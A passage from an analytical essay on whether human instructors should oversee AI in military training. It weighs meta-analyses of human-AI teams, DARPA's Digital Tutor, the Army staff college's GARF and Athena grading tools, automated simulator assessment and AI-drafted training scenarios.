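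Kahneman and Klein also reject the harshest reading of Meehl. The research has not found that clinicians miss strong, valid cues that a formula uses. Formulas do better than people when cues are weak, because they apply them consistently, and when tasks are highly predictable, because people occasionally lapse in attention. This leaves room for skilled instructors in tasks between these two extremes.

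Even there, experts often do not know which cues they are responding to, so researchers cannot expect them to explain their decisions accurately. An instructor may rightly sense that a crew is about to make a mistake and then give the crew the wrong reason in the after-action review. Judgement includes being able to give reasons, so accurate intuition alone is not enough to support the premise.

### Premise 3: whether the combination is better

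Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

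| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
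| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first row gives solid evidence that AI helps people, which is the finding that supporters of human-machine teams tend to need. The second row contradicts the third premise as a general rule. On average, an organisation would have done better to use only the human or only the AI, whichever was stronger.

The last two rows, which matter most, come from experiments with the same design. People working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so the people made the AI's results worse. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI again scored 73, and together they reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems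 they studied, a person made the final decision, the arrangement armed forces promise.

The figures are more encouraging for staff who draft scenarios with software than for instructors who check its grades, because writing an inject is a creation task, while giving a pass or a fail is a choice between set options. But the evidence on creation tasks comes from only 34 results, and the average gain could be zero. Results also varied greatly between experiments, whose participants included doctors, students and online workers, so the average can't be applied directly to flight instructors. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference, so a better dashboard may not fix the problem.

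The average loss may also depend on which years one counts. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that the 2022 and 2023 experiments alone showed no overall effect. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of newer, generative AI systems that AI agents keep up to date, nevertheless finds much the same pattern as the original result, with combinations of people and AI doing better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

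In two other studies from 2026, combining human and AI answers gained little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), it added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's score. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could not have gained more than that. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and saw more potential in combining answers, but the methods they tried added little on average to the better single source. People who received AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An instructor is in the loop mainly to correct such errors, so a school that tracked only overall accuracy could miss this decline.

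One problem is that people and machines often work from the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the machine's advice as independent when it is not. An instructor who notices a slow intercept, then sees a low score the software based on it, may count the same fact twice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists made this error and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Their average performance did not improve with the predictions.

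In the Bayesian model, even imperfect people benefit from AI when their evidence overlaps little with the machine's, although automation eventually performs better if the machine keeps improving. This supports keeping an instructor who listens to the crew's voices and watches where they look, assuming that the software has only the simulator's log. The case is much weaker for an instructor who sees only what the dashboard displays.

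Dividing the work between the instructor and software may help more than having the instructor check the software's work. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to be strong evidence. *AutoAnalysis*, however, finds an association between division of labour and better results. In training, software would time the intercept and the instructor would decide whether the pilot had good reason to be slow. The third premise has the least support when the instructor instead approves a finished grade.

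### A machine that taught better than the classroom

The most serious counterexample to the argument is the Digital Tutor, which predates today's language models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, worked on it with the U.S. Navy from 2009 to 2012 for newly recruited information technology (IT) sailors. Fletcher and Morrison (2014) report the results in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*. They worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which ran four of the five assessments as an outside evaluator.

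The developers first auditioned civilian experts in half-hour tutoring sessions and chose 24 who were good at both an IT subject and teaching it one to one. These experts taught a 16-week course, and the developers recorded all of it. About half of the project's funding went into finding the tutors and creating and running the course. An expert, usually one who had taught the material, then worked with an engineer to reproduce the teaching in software.

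Sailors using the tutor worked on real Navy systems. One part of the software inferred from each sailor's actions what the sailor understood or misunderstood. Another part selected the next problem, and a third conducted a typed dialogue. Following the human experts' habits, the tutor rarely gave a correct answer or a direct hint. It asked sailors why something had or had not worked and questioned right answers as well as wrong ones. Fast learners received harder problems instead of finishing early.

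The final assessment in 2012 compared three groups of twelve. The first had just finished the 16-week tutor, and the second a 35-week course of lectures and laboratory work. The third were fleet technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom their commands had picked as especially capable. Participants worked in teams of three on faults taken from about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore.

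The tutor's teams solved 104 of the 140 problems they attempted, the fleet teams solved 52 of 100, and the classroom teams solved 33 of 87. In the table, a positive effect size means the tutor's graduates had the higher number.

| Measure (average) | Tutor | Fleet | Classroom | Effect size against fleet | Effect size against classroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting score | 132.4 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
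| Harmful changes left per problem | 0.30 | 0.98 | 1.01 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Unnecessary steps per problem | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.40 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Written knowledge test | 271.5 | 132.1 | 164.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Interview rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 1.93 | 2.11 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Security exercise, per cent | 44.4 | 69.2 | 45.1 | −1.0 | 0.0 |

Education researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. The troubleshooting figures are so extreme partly because they compare only four teams per group, and team scores tend to vary less than individual ones. An earlier assessment tested people individually, with twenty in each group. Sailors who had used an unfinished version for seven weeks beat graduates of a 19-week classroom course by 1.9 standard deviations, which is still very large. Fletcher and Morrison acknowledge that the groups were small and that the strength of the comparisons is open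 to dispute. The report gives two different effect sizes for a further exercise in network design, which had only two teams per group, so it is weak evidence.

Navy instructors still had several jobs in the course. They kept order in the classroom, stepped in when the software flagged a problem with its dialogue, taught students to handle hardware and ran two-hour study halls at the end of the day for about five students at a time. They also introduced recruits to the Navy's culture and told sea stories. Fletcher and Morrison call the instructors essential. But in an earlier test, students with four weeks of tutoring averaged 126 on a knowledge test, while ten Navy IT instructors averaged 96. These scores make it hard to argue that the course worked because of the instructors' superior technical judgement.

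Fletcher and Morrison themselves draw the connection with Meehl, suggesting that if formulas can outperform the experts they imitate, a digital tutor might outperform the human tutors it was modelled on. The early evidence is inconclusive. Sailors who used the finished software averaged 158 on two parts of the knowledge test, against 144 for those taught by the human experts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

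The Digital Tutor refutes a strong form of the argument, that a human instructor must lead the teaching of any complex skill. Network troubleshooting is complex, and some of the tutor's problems were open-ended and took half an hour or more. But learners soon find out whether their repair worked, and the Navy had thousands of past cases to build problems from. The task met most of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm.

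The more useful boundary for the argument is therefore whether people can agree on what success looks like and check it promptly, rather than how messy or difficult the task is. Even here, checking took some judgement. Three examiners had to agree on a score from 0 to 5 for each repair. A 4 counted as solved, but a 3, given for a workaround that would need later attention, did not. The examiners' ratings rarely differed by more than one point, but one point could decide whether a repair counted as solved.

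The security exercise shows how the software depended on the human tutors it was modelled on. The Navy had recalled the main security expert shortly after the human-taught course began. The replacements were less expert, and lectures took the place of much of the tutoring. Graduates of the finished software tutor did no better in security than the classroom group and scored well below the fleet. With so few teams, the gap with the fleet was not statistically significant, but an earlier group taught mostly by human tutors was also weak in security.

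No one compared the tutor alone with the same tutor supervised by an instructor who could overrule it, so the assessments cannot show whether such an instructor would have improved the course. The meta-analyses give reason to doubt that one would have if the instructor knew less than the software's designers did.

### Premises 4 and 5: reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Armed forces could accept everything above and still insist on involving a person, because someone must answer for the result. If a faulty grade ends a pilot's career, the pilot is entitled to an explanation from somebody with the power to correct it. This supports having a responsible officer, but it does not require that officer to judge every item. A range officer, for example, can answer for electronic targets without measuring each bullet hole. How much an officer can answer for without judging it personally is a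 legal and organisational question.

The fifth premise is that people who don't exercise judgement lose it or never acquire it. This would give instructors a reason to grade some sessions unaided even when the software grades well. The premise matters more for trainees, because the purpose of training is often to develop their judgement. How quickly such deskilling happens, and in which tasks, is an empirical question, and none of the accuracy figures measures it.

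### Substitution or augmentation

Writers on military AI often describe a choice between substitution, in which a machine takes over a person's role, and augmentation, in which it makes the person more capable. A post from the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, uses history to argue for augmentation. Roman legionaries carried about 45 kilograms, and American soldiers carry about the same today. The post argues that each time equipment became lighter or better, armies gave soldiers more to do. When tanks replaced horses, cavalrymen became tank crewmen with a wider range of tasks.

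The post mainly recommends using AI in training, where varied machine-generated scenarios could prepare soldiers for the uncertainty of battle. It claims that repeated exposure builds faster recognition, which fits Kahneman and Klein's account of practice, provided that the scenarios contain the right cues. But training could prepare soldiers better and still employ fewer instructors. Trainees might see the virtual instructor that MAK described to MS&T as augmentation, while an instructor who lost a job to it would call it substitution, and we can't tell which description is right from the history of the infantryman's load.

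The best argument for replacing human tutors with machines is that human experts are scarce. One-to-one tutoring teaches more than a classroom does, but no armed force can afford an expert for every recruit. About 2,000 sailors a year entered the Navy's basic IT course when DARPA chose it, and the fleet was sending some 5,000 problems a year ashore because its technicians could not solve them. For most of those sailors the alternative to software was a lecture, so it makes little sense to reject a good software tutor in favour of a human expert they would not have had.

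Consistency is a second advantage, and it matters to trainees. Kahneman and Klein cite personal loans, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers and made decisions fairer, faster and cheaper. The Digital Tutor also seems to have spread learning more evenly than classroom teaching did. Fletcher and Morrison measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. On the individual troubleshooting test, it was 0.47 for the tutor's students and 0.69 for the classroom group, many of whom scored zero.

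It is less clear whether software costs less than instructors. Software can teach thousands at little extra expense, but building a tutor as good as DARPA's first required two dozen experts and a complete human-taught course. That investment suits a stable subject with many students. Instructors may well be cheaper for a course that twenty officers take each year, or for a weapon whose tactics change every few months. Fletcher reports that a 2017 workshop held by the Institute for Defense Analyses with the U.S. National Academies reached a consensus that digital tutors were ready for wider and more routine use. The panel on readiness was considering technical skills, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to command and tactics.

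### Which tasks the argument covers

Under this argument, an instructor has no reason to repeat work that a reliable instrument does better, such as timing a drill or counting hits. People are needed to choose the standard and to notice when a sensor fails. Kahneman and Klein support replacing people with algorithms in some tasks, but still want people to monitor how the algorithms perform and whether conditions have changed. They warn that this supervision is difficult because operators become passive.

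In technical subjects where results come quickly and can be checked, software can lead the teaching if experts have designed it well. Instructors are then most useful for the problems the software cannot handle and the parts of military life it does not teach. A school with enough past results to build a formula for predicting who will pass a course should rely on it, and an instructor's confidence is a poor reason to override it.

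Writing scenarios is a more promising task for people and machines to work on together, although the measured advantage is small and uncertain. The case for human judgement is strongest in tactical and staff problems that have several defensible answers, where the instructor has seen many similar situations and has evidence that the software lacks. In the case of the lieutenant at the bridge, software should supply the time of the withdrawal and the positions of both platoons. The instructor should decide whether leaving was right and be able to tell the lieutenant why.

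## Who decides the grade when a machine assesses trainees

Faculty at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College grade more than 19,200 essays a year, and the college has built two AI tools to help them. The Guided Analytical Recommended Feedback system (GARF) drafts comments on an essay but gives no grade. Athena recommends a grade, which the instructor may reject. With either tool, the instructor is the release authority, the person who must approve a machine's output before trainees see it or it counts. But only Athena lets an instructor accept a grade without working it out.

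### Feedback without a grade

Thomas Crowson, Richard McConnell and Forrest Woolley, who all work at the college, describe GARF in Small Wars Journal's *Achieving Cognitive Overmatch Through Human-AI Teaming*. The system follows a detailed prompt that Crowson and Woolley wrote, and processes an essay together with the lesson plans, readings and grading rubric. Brushwood (2025) reports in *U.S. Army Command and General Staff College Quality Assurance Office drives educational excellence* that it produces two or three pages of comments in about six seconds. The instructor reads the comments, reviews the essay, edits the comments and then sets the grade.

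Instructors can use as much or as little of the draft as they like, but they see its two pages of strengths and weaknesses before reading the essay, and those pages already suggest a grade. The people who wrote the prompt also have some influence, because whatever they told the system to look for can appear in the draft comments on any essay. Some of the consistency that the developers credit to GARF therefore comes from moving decisions about emphasis from many instructors to the two who wrote the prompt. That may well be an improvement if the alternative is an overworked instructor who corrects the grammar and has no time for the argument.

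The college's distance-education department tried GARF for a month in two courses, while a government shutdown kept civilian faculty away. Grading throughput was 57 per cent higher than the average for the previous five months. Brushwood adds that GARF cut the time needed to analyse and grade a paper by about 55 per cent. At that speed, an instructor could grade 2.2 times as many papers in the same hours, so the two figures are compatible if the depleted department worked about 70 per cent of its usual grading hours, but Crowson and his co-authors don't report the hours.

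The trial also had no comparison group grading without GARF in the same month. Staff may have worked longer during the emergency, or more essays may have been due. Output rose while staff numbers fell, so GARF probably does save time, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

Throughput also measures only the number of papers. The trial did not measure whether the comments were right, how much of each draft the instructors changed, whether grades shifted or whether students wrote better essays afterwards. Brushwood says GARF's assessments were 90 to 95 per cent accurate but does not explain what counted as accurate or who checked. In Small Wars Journal's *Beyond the Grade*, Crowson, Woolley and McConnell base their case on the quality of feedback instead of its volume. They report, without giving measurements, "measurable gains" in depth, timeliness and consistency.

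Researchers in Estonia have compared human, machine and combined feedback, although with civilians. *The Future of Crisis Response Training* (Kasepalu, Polikarpus and colleagues, 2025) used assessments of 85 rescue-service incident commanders who had dealt with the same simulated school fire. Assessors scored each commander on 72 criteria and wrote feedback straight afterwards. For some of these comments, a language model produced two alternatives, one written from the scores alone and the other a revision of the human text. Two experts then rated all three versions without knowing which was which.

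Both experts gave the lowest average rating to the feedback written from scores alone. One rated the revised text significantly higher than the original, while the other's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The original text was also fairly easy to improve, because Kasepalu and colleagues had asked the model to revise comments that scored poorly in an earlier round. They did not test whether any of the feedback helped commanders learn.

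The model did better with more evidence. For one staged assessment, the researchers gave it a transcript of the simulation and the discussion afterwards. An expert rated the quality of its feedback at 4.22 out of 5, against 4.50 for a human assessor's. The gap was wider for learning potential, at 3.78 against 4.50. One case is very little evidence, but the result fits the common-sense view that a model can't give specific advice about a fire if it is given only the scores. GARF is given the whole essay, so this should be less of a problem for it.

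### A recommended grade

Athena, which soldiers at the college developed, does more of the grading. Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Joyce, the college's chief of digital education and faculty development, describes it in *AI-First Professional Military Education* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An instructor selects a paper, and Athena compares it with the rubric, the exam question and the learning objectives. Athena then recommends a grade, and the instructor decides whether to accept it.

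One of Athena's more useful results came from early versions, which found conflicting directions in some of the college's exam questions and rubrics. Students had already complained in surveys that these directions confused them, and faculty used Athena's suggestions to revise the documents for the following year. An instructor can check such a finding by reading the conflicting directions, without relying on the software's assessment of any essay.

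To test the grading, the college had Athena blindly grade 50 exams that faculty had already graded. It came within five percentage points of the faculty grade on 84 per cent of them. The two grades differed by an average of 2.6 points in either direction, and the standard deviation of the differences was 3.7. Joyce takes this as evidence that a properly instructed AI agent can grade consistently and in line with human graders.

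Similar claims about grading at Fort Leavenworth, where the college is based, are more than twenty years old. An Army Research Institute flyer, *Automatically Critiquing Writing for Army Educational Settings*, advertised commercial software called the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which had graded captains' assignments at a staff school there, supposedly as well as the better instructors. Streeter, Psotka and colleagues, some of whom worked for the company that made the software, report in *The Credible Grading Machine* that the Army and Air Force staff colleges also used it to critique senior officers' papers. Faculty at the college were still struggling with thousands of essays in 2025, so the earlier success evidently did not solve the problem.

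### How good is agreement within five points?

Agreement figures mean little without the spread of the grades. If faculty grades followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, about two-thirds of papers would be within 4 points of the mean. A program that gave every paper the mean grade, without reading any of them, would then differ from the faculty by about 3.2 points on average and come within 5 points on about 79 per cent of papers. Athena's 2.6 points and 84 per cent would be only slightly better.

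Joyce does not report the spread of the faculty grades, and the table shows how much it matters. For a bell curve, the average difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The last column assumes that Athena's grades were as spread out as the faculty's. The correlation between them is then 1 − 3.7²/(2*s*²), where 3.7 is the reported number of points and *s* is the standard deviation of the grades. A correlation of 1 would mean that Athena's grades predict the faculty's perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are no help in predicting them.

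| Standard deviation of faculty grades | Average difference if every paper gets the mean | Papers within five points if every paper gets the mean | Correlation between Athena and faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.4 points | 90% | 0.24 |
| 4 points | 3.2 points | 79% | 0.57 |
| 6 points | 4.8 points | 60% | 0.81 |
| 8 points | 6.4 points | 47% | 0.89 |

Athena would be an impressive grader if the spread were 8 points, but if it were 3, a program that ignored the papers would do better on both measures that Joyce emphasises.

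Grades at the college can be tightly bunched. In *The Socrates Project* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Joyce reports that an instructor's grades for about 65 officers on a different assignment averaged 97.78 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.79 and a minimum of 93. A program that gave everyone 98 would have been within five points of the instructor's grade every time. Grades on the exams in Athena's test may have varied much more, but the college should publish the spread, along with the correlation, before anyone relies on the 84 per cent.

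A second set of human grades would also help. Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* describes the usual way to validate essay-scoring software, which is to compare machine-human agreement with the agreement between two people. Athena's 2.6 is very good if two instructors at the college typically differ by four points, but poor if they differ by one.

Joyce treats the blind test as evidence of consistency, meaning that the same paper gets the same grade each time, but even excellent agreement would not establish this. He points out that the same instructor may grade differently after breakfast and late at night. A better test would be to run the same exam through Athena several times, which he does not report doing.

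A machine's grades can match instructors' grades and still not be valid, meaning that they do not reflect what the exam is supposed to measure. If instructors unconsciously reward fluent prose and the software does too, both will undervalue an officer who has a better plan but writes awkwardly. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, note that most essay-scoring systems try to mimic human scores as closely as possible. They argue that how a machine computes its score matters, because explicit links between features of the writing and the score make the result easier to defend. Instructors also need those links when they have to explain a grade to a student.

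### Simulated panels

To represent disagreement among graders, the developers then had Athena simulate 50 faculty members, ten each of five types. One type follows the rubric exactly, another gives most weight to the overall argument, a third checks doctrine, a fourth is strict, and a fifth is lenient. The developers also ran a copy of Athena on a second language model, bringing the total to 100 simulated graders. An instructor might see a mean grade of 85, with 95 graders giving a B and the other five an A or a C. Joyce regards this kind of dissent as "a quantification of uncertainty".

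It isn't clear that the range of grades from lenient and strict graders shows how hard a paper is to grade. Suppose the lenient instruction adds five points to the grade the model would otherwise give, and the strict instruction subtracts five. Every paper would then have a ten-point range, whether it was easy or hard to grade, because of the instructions the developers chose. A different mix of graders would produce a different range for the same paper.

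The simulated graders can also all make the same mistake. If the underlying model lacks the information that the Army has replaced a manual, all 50 may accept an argument that relies on the old one, and the instructor will see a reassuring consensus. Fifty human graders can share mistakes too, but they draw on experience from different careers. Using two models is an improvement, since a difference between their grades shows that the grade depends partly on the choice of model, but both can still be wrong in the same way.

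The college could find out whether the panels measure anything by having several instructors grade the same papers independently. If the simulated graders disagree most on the papers that divide the instructors, their disagreement is useful information. Until then, an instructor would do better to look at the reasons behind an unusual grade than at how many simulated graders gave it. For example, a complaint that the student misread a doctrinal term is easy to check against the paper.

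### From recommending grades to giving them

The college has since given software more authority over grades in an elective that teaches officers to build AI agents. Joyce wrote about this experiment too, and DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* identifies him as one of the course's instructors and developers. An agent called Socrates questioned each student and then wrote a two-page paper from the answers. The conversation counted for 90 per cent of the grade and the paper for 10.

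For the first group, an instructor read every conversation, which averaged 15 pages, and set the grades. Joyce concluded from this review and the earlier work on Athena that the software was ready to give percentage grades. For the second group, a separate evaluator program gave the grades and faculty only made spot checks. Students who disagreed with their final grade could add a statement to the report that went to the instructor.

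Joyce describes the statement as a request for a human in the loop. For most students, though, the instructor seems to have been closer to on the loop, because the program had already given a final grade and a person would look closely only if something prompted them to. Student objections are also a one-sided check, because a student whose grade is too high has no reason to complain.

The two groups had almost the same average, 97.78 and 97.60 per cent, but this is weak evidence of the evaluator's accuracy. Students in the second group could ask for their current grade and keep talking until they were satisfied, and most continued until they reached 95. If the evaluator had been slightly too strict, students could have talked for longer and received much the same grade. Instructors could check its accuracy better by grading a random sample of the conversations without seeing the program's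 grades.

### Grading performance in a simulator

An instructor or a program can grade an essay directly, but in a simulator, software first has to work out what the trainee did from a stream of positions, control movements and speech.

In *Behavior-Based Performance Optimization in Emerging Training Environments*, Zlatkin, Koufogazos and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that their employer developed for B-52 crews learning to refuel in the air. An instructor rates 13 behaviours, such as the timeliness of throttle adjustments, from 1 for a novice to 5 for an expert, with a description of each level. The software adds flight data, including when the bomber made and lost contact with the tanker. It also applies a simple test, which a pilot passes with more than five minutes of total contact and no more than three disconnections.

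The after-action review puts the instructor's ratings and the simulator's automated entries on one video timeline. Ratings carry the instructor's initials, and automated entries carry a gear symbol. This is a sensible design because a student who wants to dispute an entry can see whether it came from a person or the simulator, and can watch that moment again.

The developers also wanted software to produce ratings by itself. They began with ten recorded sessions, five by student pilots and five by instructor pilots, which one expert had rated. The model could not reliably rate a session from 1 to 5 using the flight data. When it only had to separate "good" from "needs improvement", it was right for eight of the ten sessions. With so few sessions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 44 to 97 per cent. The sample also mixed instructors with students, who are easier to tell apart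 than good and weak students.

Another model rated individual behaviours and came within one rank of the expert's rating 72 to 94 per cent of the time. This measure has the same weakness as Athena's five-point margin, because a program that always answered 3 would be within one rank of every rating except 1 and 5. The models also failed to detect when something worth rating had happened, so an instructor watching the video still had to notice the moment before software could help assess it.

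van Oijen, Bellucci and van Oldenbeek (2025), in *Context-Aware Human Performance Measurement for Simulation-based Tactical Training*, explain why some of this is easier to automate than the rest. For some tasks, experts can state the standard and developers can turn it into rules. A fighter controller, for instance, has to describe the position of enemy aircraft over the radio in a set form. The software transcribes the controller's words, works out the correct description from the aircraft's positions and compares the two. A language model then explains any discrepancy.

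Other tasks depend on tacit knowledge, which experts can't fully put into words. After firing a certain type of missile, a pilot must keep the target on radar while staying as far from it as possible, and the target may turn at any moment. Van Oijen and colleagues trained a model to score this manoeuvre. Recordings of human experts were scarce, so they used manoeuvres flown by a simulated pilot that followed documented rules.

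A model trained this way could have learned to follow those rules in many situations, but it is hard to see how it could have learned the part of the skill that experts never wrote down.

The Dutch team has tested the software only with simulated pilots and has not yet measured its value in training people. It also expects automated assessment to work best in standard scenarios, because unforeseen situations may have no predefined correct answer. This matters for NATO, which hopes to assess its largest exercises with a tenth of the present staff. Software could plausibly check whether a headquarters sent a report on time and in the right format. Judging whether its plan was a good response to an unexpected crisis is much closer to the tasks that van Oijen and colleagues would leave to an instructor, with measurements to help.

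### Does grading prepare officers to question targeting advice?

Joyce wants Athena to do more than save time. He compares grading with the kill chain, the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. In both, someone identifies an object, applies criteria to it and receives a recommendation from an AI agent before making the final decision. He argues that faculty should question an AI's grades hundreds of times before the Army asks a commander to question an AI's targeting advice under fire. Colleges would also find out, at low risk, whether AI improves human decisions.

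Some of these habits could carry over. An instructor who has found a contradiction in Athena's rubric may be more likely to ask what instructions a targeting system is following. Joyce's advice to look for disagreement that an average can hide is also sound. He acknowledges that war is far more chaotic than a classroom.

However, the blind test does not address his main hypothesis, because it compared Athena's grades with grades that faculty had given without it. To learn whether AI improves human decisions, the college would also have to measure how well faculty grade when they can see Athena's recommendation, and it would need a standard for a good grade other than what faculty usually give.

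Faculty also get most of the practice in questioning the recommendations, while the students, who need it more because they are about to take up posts in military units, only receive the grades. The college could fix this fairly easily by having students review Athena's assessments of sample papers.

A harder problem is that an instructor can read the whole essay, while an officer who receives a targeting recommendation may have only a few images and reports, some already interpreted by the software. If Athena flags an essay for ignoring logistics, the instructor can look for the paragraph on logistics. The officer may be looking at a scene that an enemy has arranged to deceive both the officer and the software. The officer most needs to recognise what evidence is missing, which grading an essay seldom requires.

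Grading also differs from targeting in that grades can be averaged. When one grader gives 80 and another gives 90, 85 is a reasonable compromise, and the student can appeal later. An officer deciding whether to strike a vehicle has no such middle option. If 95 simulated analysts classify the vehicle as a missile launcher and five as an ambulance, averaging their answers is useless, and the officer has to find out what led the other five to classify it as an ambulance.

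Grading also gives instructors poor feedback on when to overrule a machine. An instructor who changes Athena's 84 to a 90 rarely finds out which grade was right. On Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, hundreds of such decisions could make instructors more confident without making them more skilled. Trainers could provide better feedback by planting errors in the machine's recommendations and telling instructors afterwards which ones they missed.

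Officers can also practise weapons decisions directly. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems that analyzes tactical decisions* (2026) describes software being tested in a West Point philosophy course. Cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons alongside human teams in a given tactical situation, and the software analyses their decisions and gives them an ethical score. The cadets also reflect on and discuss their reasoning. This exercise is much closer to the decisions they may face than marking an essay, but an ethical score needs at least as much scrutiny as an essay grade.

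Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it, commanders say* reports that U.S. commanders insist AI should support the kill chain, not control it. An experiment could test whether practice in reviewing machine-made grades helps officers keep that control. One group would review grades with planted errors, a second would review simulated targeting advice with planted errors, and a third would do neither. All three would then review new targeting advice, some of it wrong. Joyce's claim would be better supported if the officers who had practised on grades caught more errors than those who had not practised. The Army would still want to know how far they fell short of the officers who had practised on targeting advice.

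## Machine-written scenarios and machine-played opponents

A machine-written inject is harder to check than a machine's comments on an essay, which an instructor can check by rereading the essay. A planner who doubts an inject has to compare it with the rest of the scenario, which may run to thousands of pages that nobody fully remembers.

### Two people and 2,000 pages

Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the U.S. Army's Civil Affairs course, used to focus on counterinsurgency. Refocusing it on large-scale combat meant rewriting more than 2,000 pages, and a team of two used language models to do it. Corson and Kuemmerlein, the majors who run the exercise, treat everything the AI produces as a draft, and people still decide what is released.

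The planners gave a language model the exercise's orders, character backstories, area studies and list of events so they could ask how a change would affect the rest of the exercise. For example, they could ask which friendly meetings on day four would no longer make sense if the enemy assassinated someone on day three. During play, the staff use AI to keep earlier characters available, so a student who got to know the county fire chief before the fighting can contact him again and get a guarded reply about sabotage. The staff also use AI to generate social media posts from rival factions, slanted news articles with comment sections, and opinion surveys that students have to analyse themselves.

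A planner can easily tell whether an email sounds like it came from a fire chief, but will find it harder to notice that it contradicts something on page 1,400 of the scenario documents. Previously, only one or two people knew the scenario well enough to notice, and the exercise slowed down while everyone else looked for them. Corson and Kuemmerlein want AI to spread that knowledge across the staff. But if new staff learn the scenario from a model's summaries and then ask the same model to check its drafts, a mistake in the summaries could survive both steps. Checking doubtful facts against the original documents would be slower but safer.

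Corson and Kuemmerlein show that a very small team can produce a large, varied exercise this way. They claim the training is now more rigorous, but they report no measured training outcomes. They also don't say how long the rewrite took, how many drafts the staff rejected or how many errors reached students. More material could make the exercise more demanding in a useful way or just give students more to read.

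### Deciding which parts need a person

*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed rule than treating everything as a draft. The team, from the University of Southern California and the Army's Command and General Staff College, began by studying how Army University's scenario writers work. The writers start with the learning objectives. They decide what size of unit the students will represent, what it must do and which forces it will have, then devise an enemy that makes those tasks necessary. Next they look for suitable terrain, such as a river that students can practise crossing. Last, they invent the events that led to war and draft the orders.

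Hans and colleagues turned this process into blocks of information, most of which depend on earlier ones. The blocks include the backstory, the map, the forces on each side, each unit's purpose, the planned responses to possible events, and the units' positions over time. Each block's colour shows how much human involvement it needs.

| Colour | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
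| Green | Writes the block | Nothing, provided the earlier blocks are accurate |
| Orange | Writes the block | Verifies it and corrects it if necessary |
| Purple | Offers options and suggestions | Makes the decisions |

A language model called the orchestrator manages the work. It alternates between reasoning about what it needs and acting on that, usually by querying a helper. Each helper is also a language model and answers from the documents for a single block. The orchestrator might query one helper about what a division has to do and another about which events would change the division's plan. If an answer seems inconsistent, it can query again.

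The models had the most trouble with maps. They confused directions and misread layouts when the researchers described terrain in words, and full map images contained too much detail for them. The map helper therefore draws a simplified picture showing only the relevant units, obstacles and routes. The orchestrator predicts where a division will be on day three of a five-day move by working out the destination, picking a route and estimating how much of it the division will have covered. It doesn't always pick the shortest route, since that may cross ground suited to an ambush.

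The proof of concept covered one orange block (unit positions over time) and one green block (the movement and manoeuvre section of a corps order). Hans and colleagues chose the green block as one of the hardest sections they considered automatable. They print the result beside the order that a human expert wrote for Pacific Pugilist, an existing Army scenario. In the table, Apple, Banana, Date and Fig are phase lines, which planners draw across a map to coordinate movement.

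| Part of the plan | Expert's order | Generated order |
|---|---|---|
| Northern flank | A brigade covers it | The same |
| 25th Infantry Division | Attacks from Apple to Banana, crosses a water obstacle, then seizes two objectives | Advances to positions west of Apple to help with the seizure of the same objectives, with no mention of a crossing |
| British 3rd Division | Attacks from Banana to Date, fights the enemy's 164 BCG and seizes an objective | Moves to attack positions along Fig, with no fight or objective |
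| 1st Armored Division | Starts moving around day 16 and passes through the other divisions around day 18 | Starts moving, with no date, and fights the 164 BCG alongside an aviation brigade |
| Long-range attacks | Shift east at three numbered decision points | Shift east "slowly" |

The generated order is fluent and names many of the right units, routes and objectives, but its plan differs from the expert's. The expert's order implies that Fig lies farther east than Date, so the generated order seems to put the British division beyond the line it was supposed to fight its way to. Some of the differences could arise because the two texts describe different moments. If the generated order describes an earlier one, that would explain why the 25th Division stops short of Apple, but not why the British are already at Fig.

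The missing water crossing may matter most for training. Students in Pacific Pugilist act as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division and plan from the corps order. If the order leaves out their division's crossing, they no longer have an instruction to plan one, although a careful student might still notice the water on the map.

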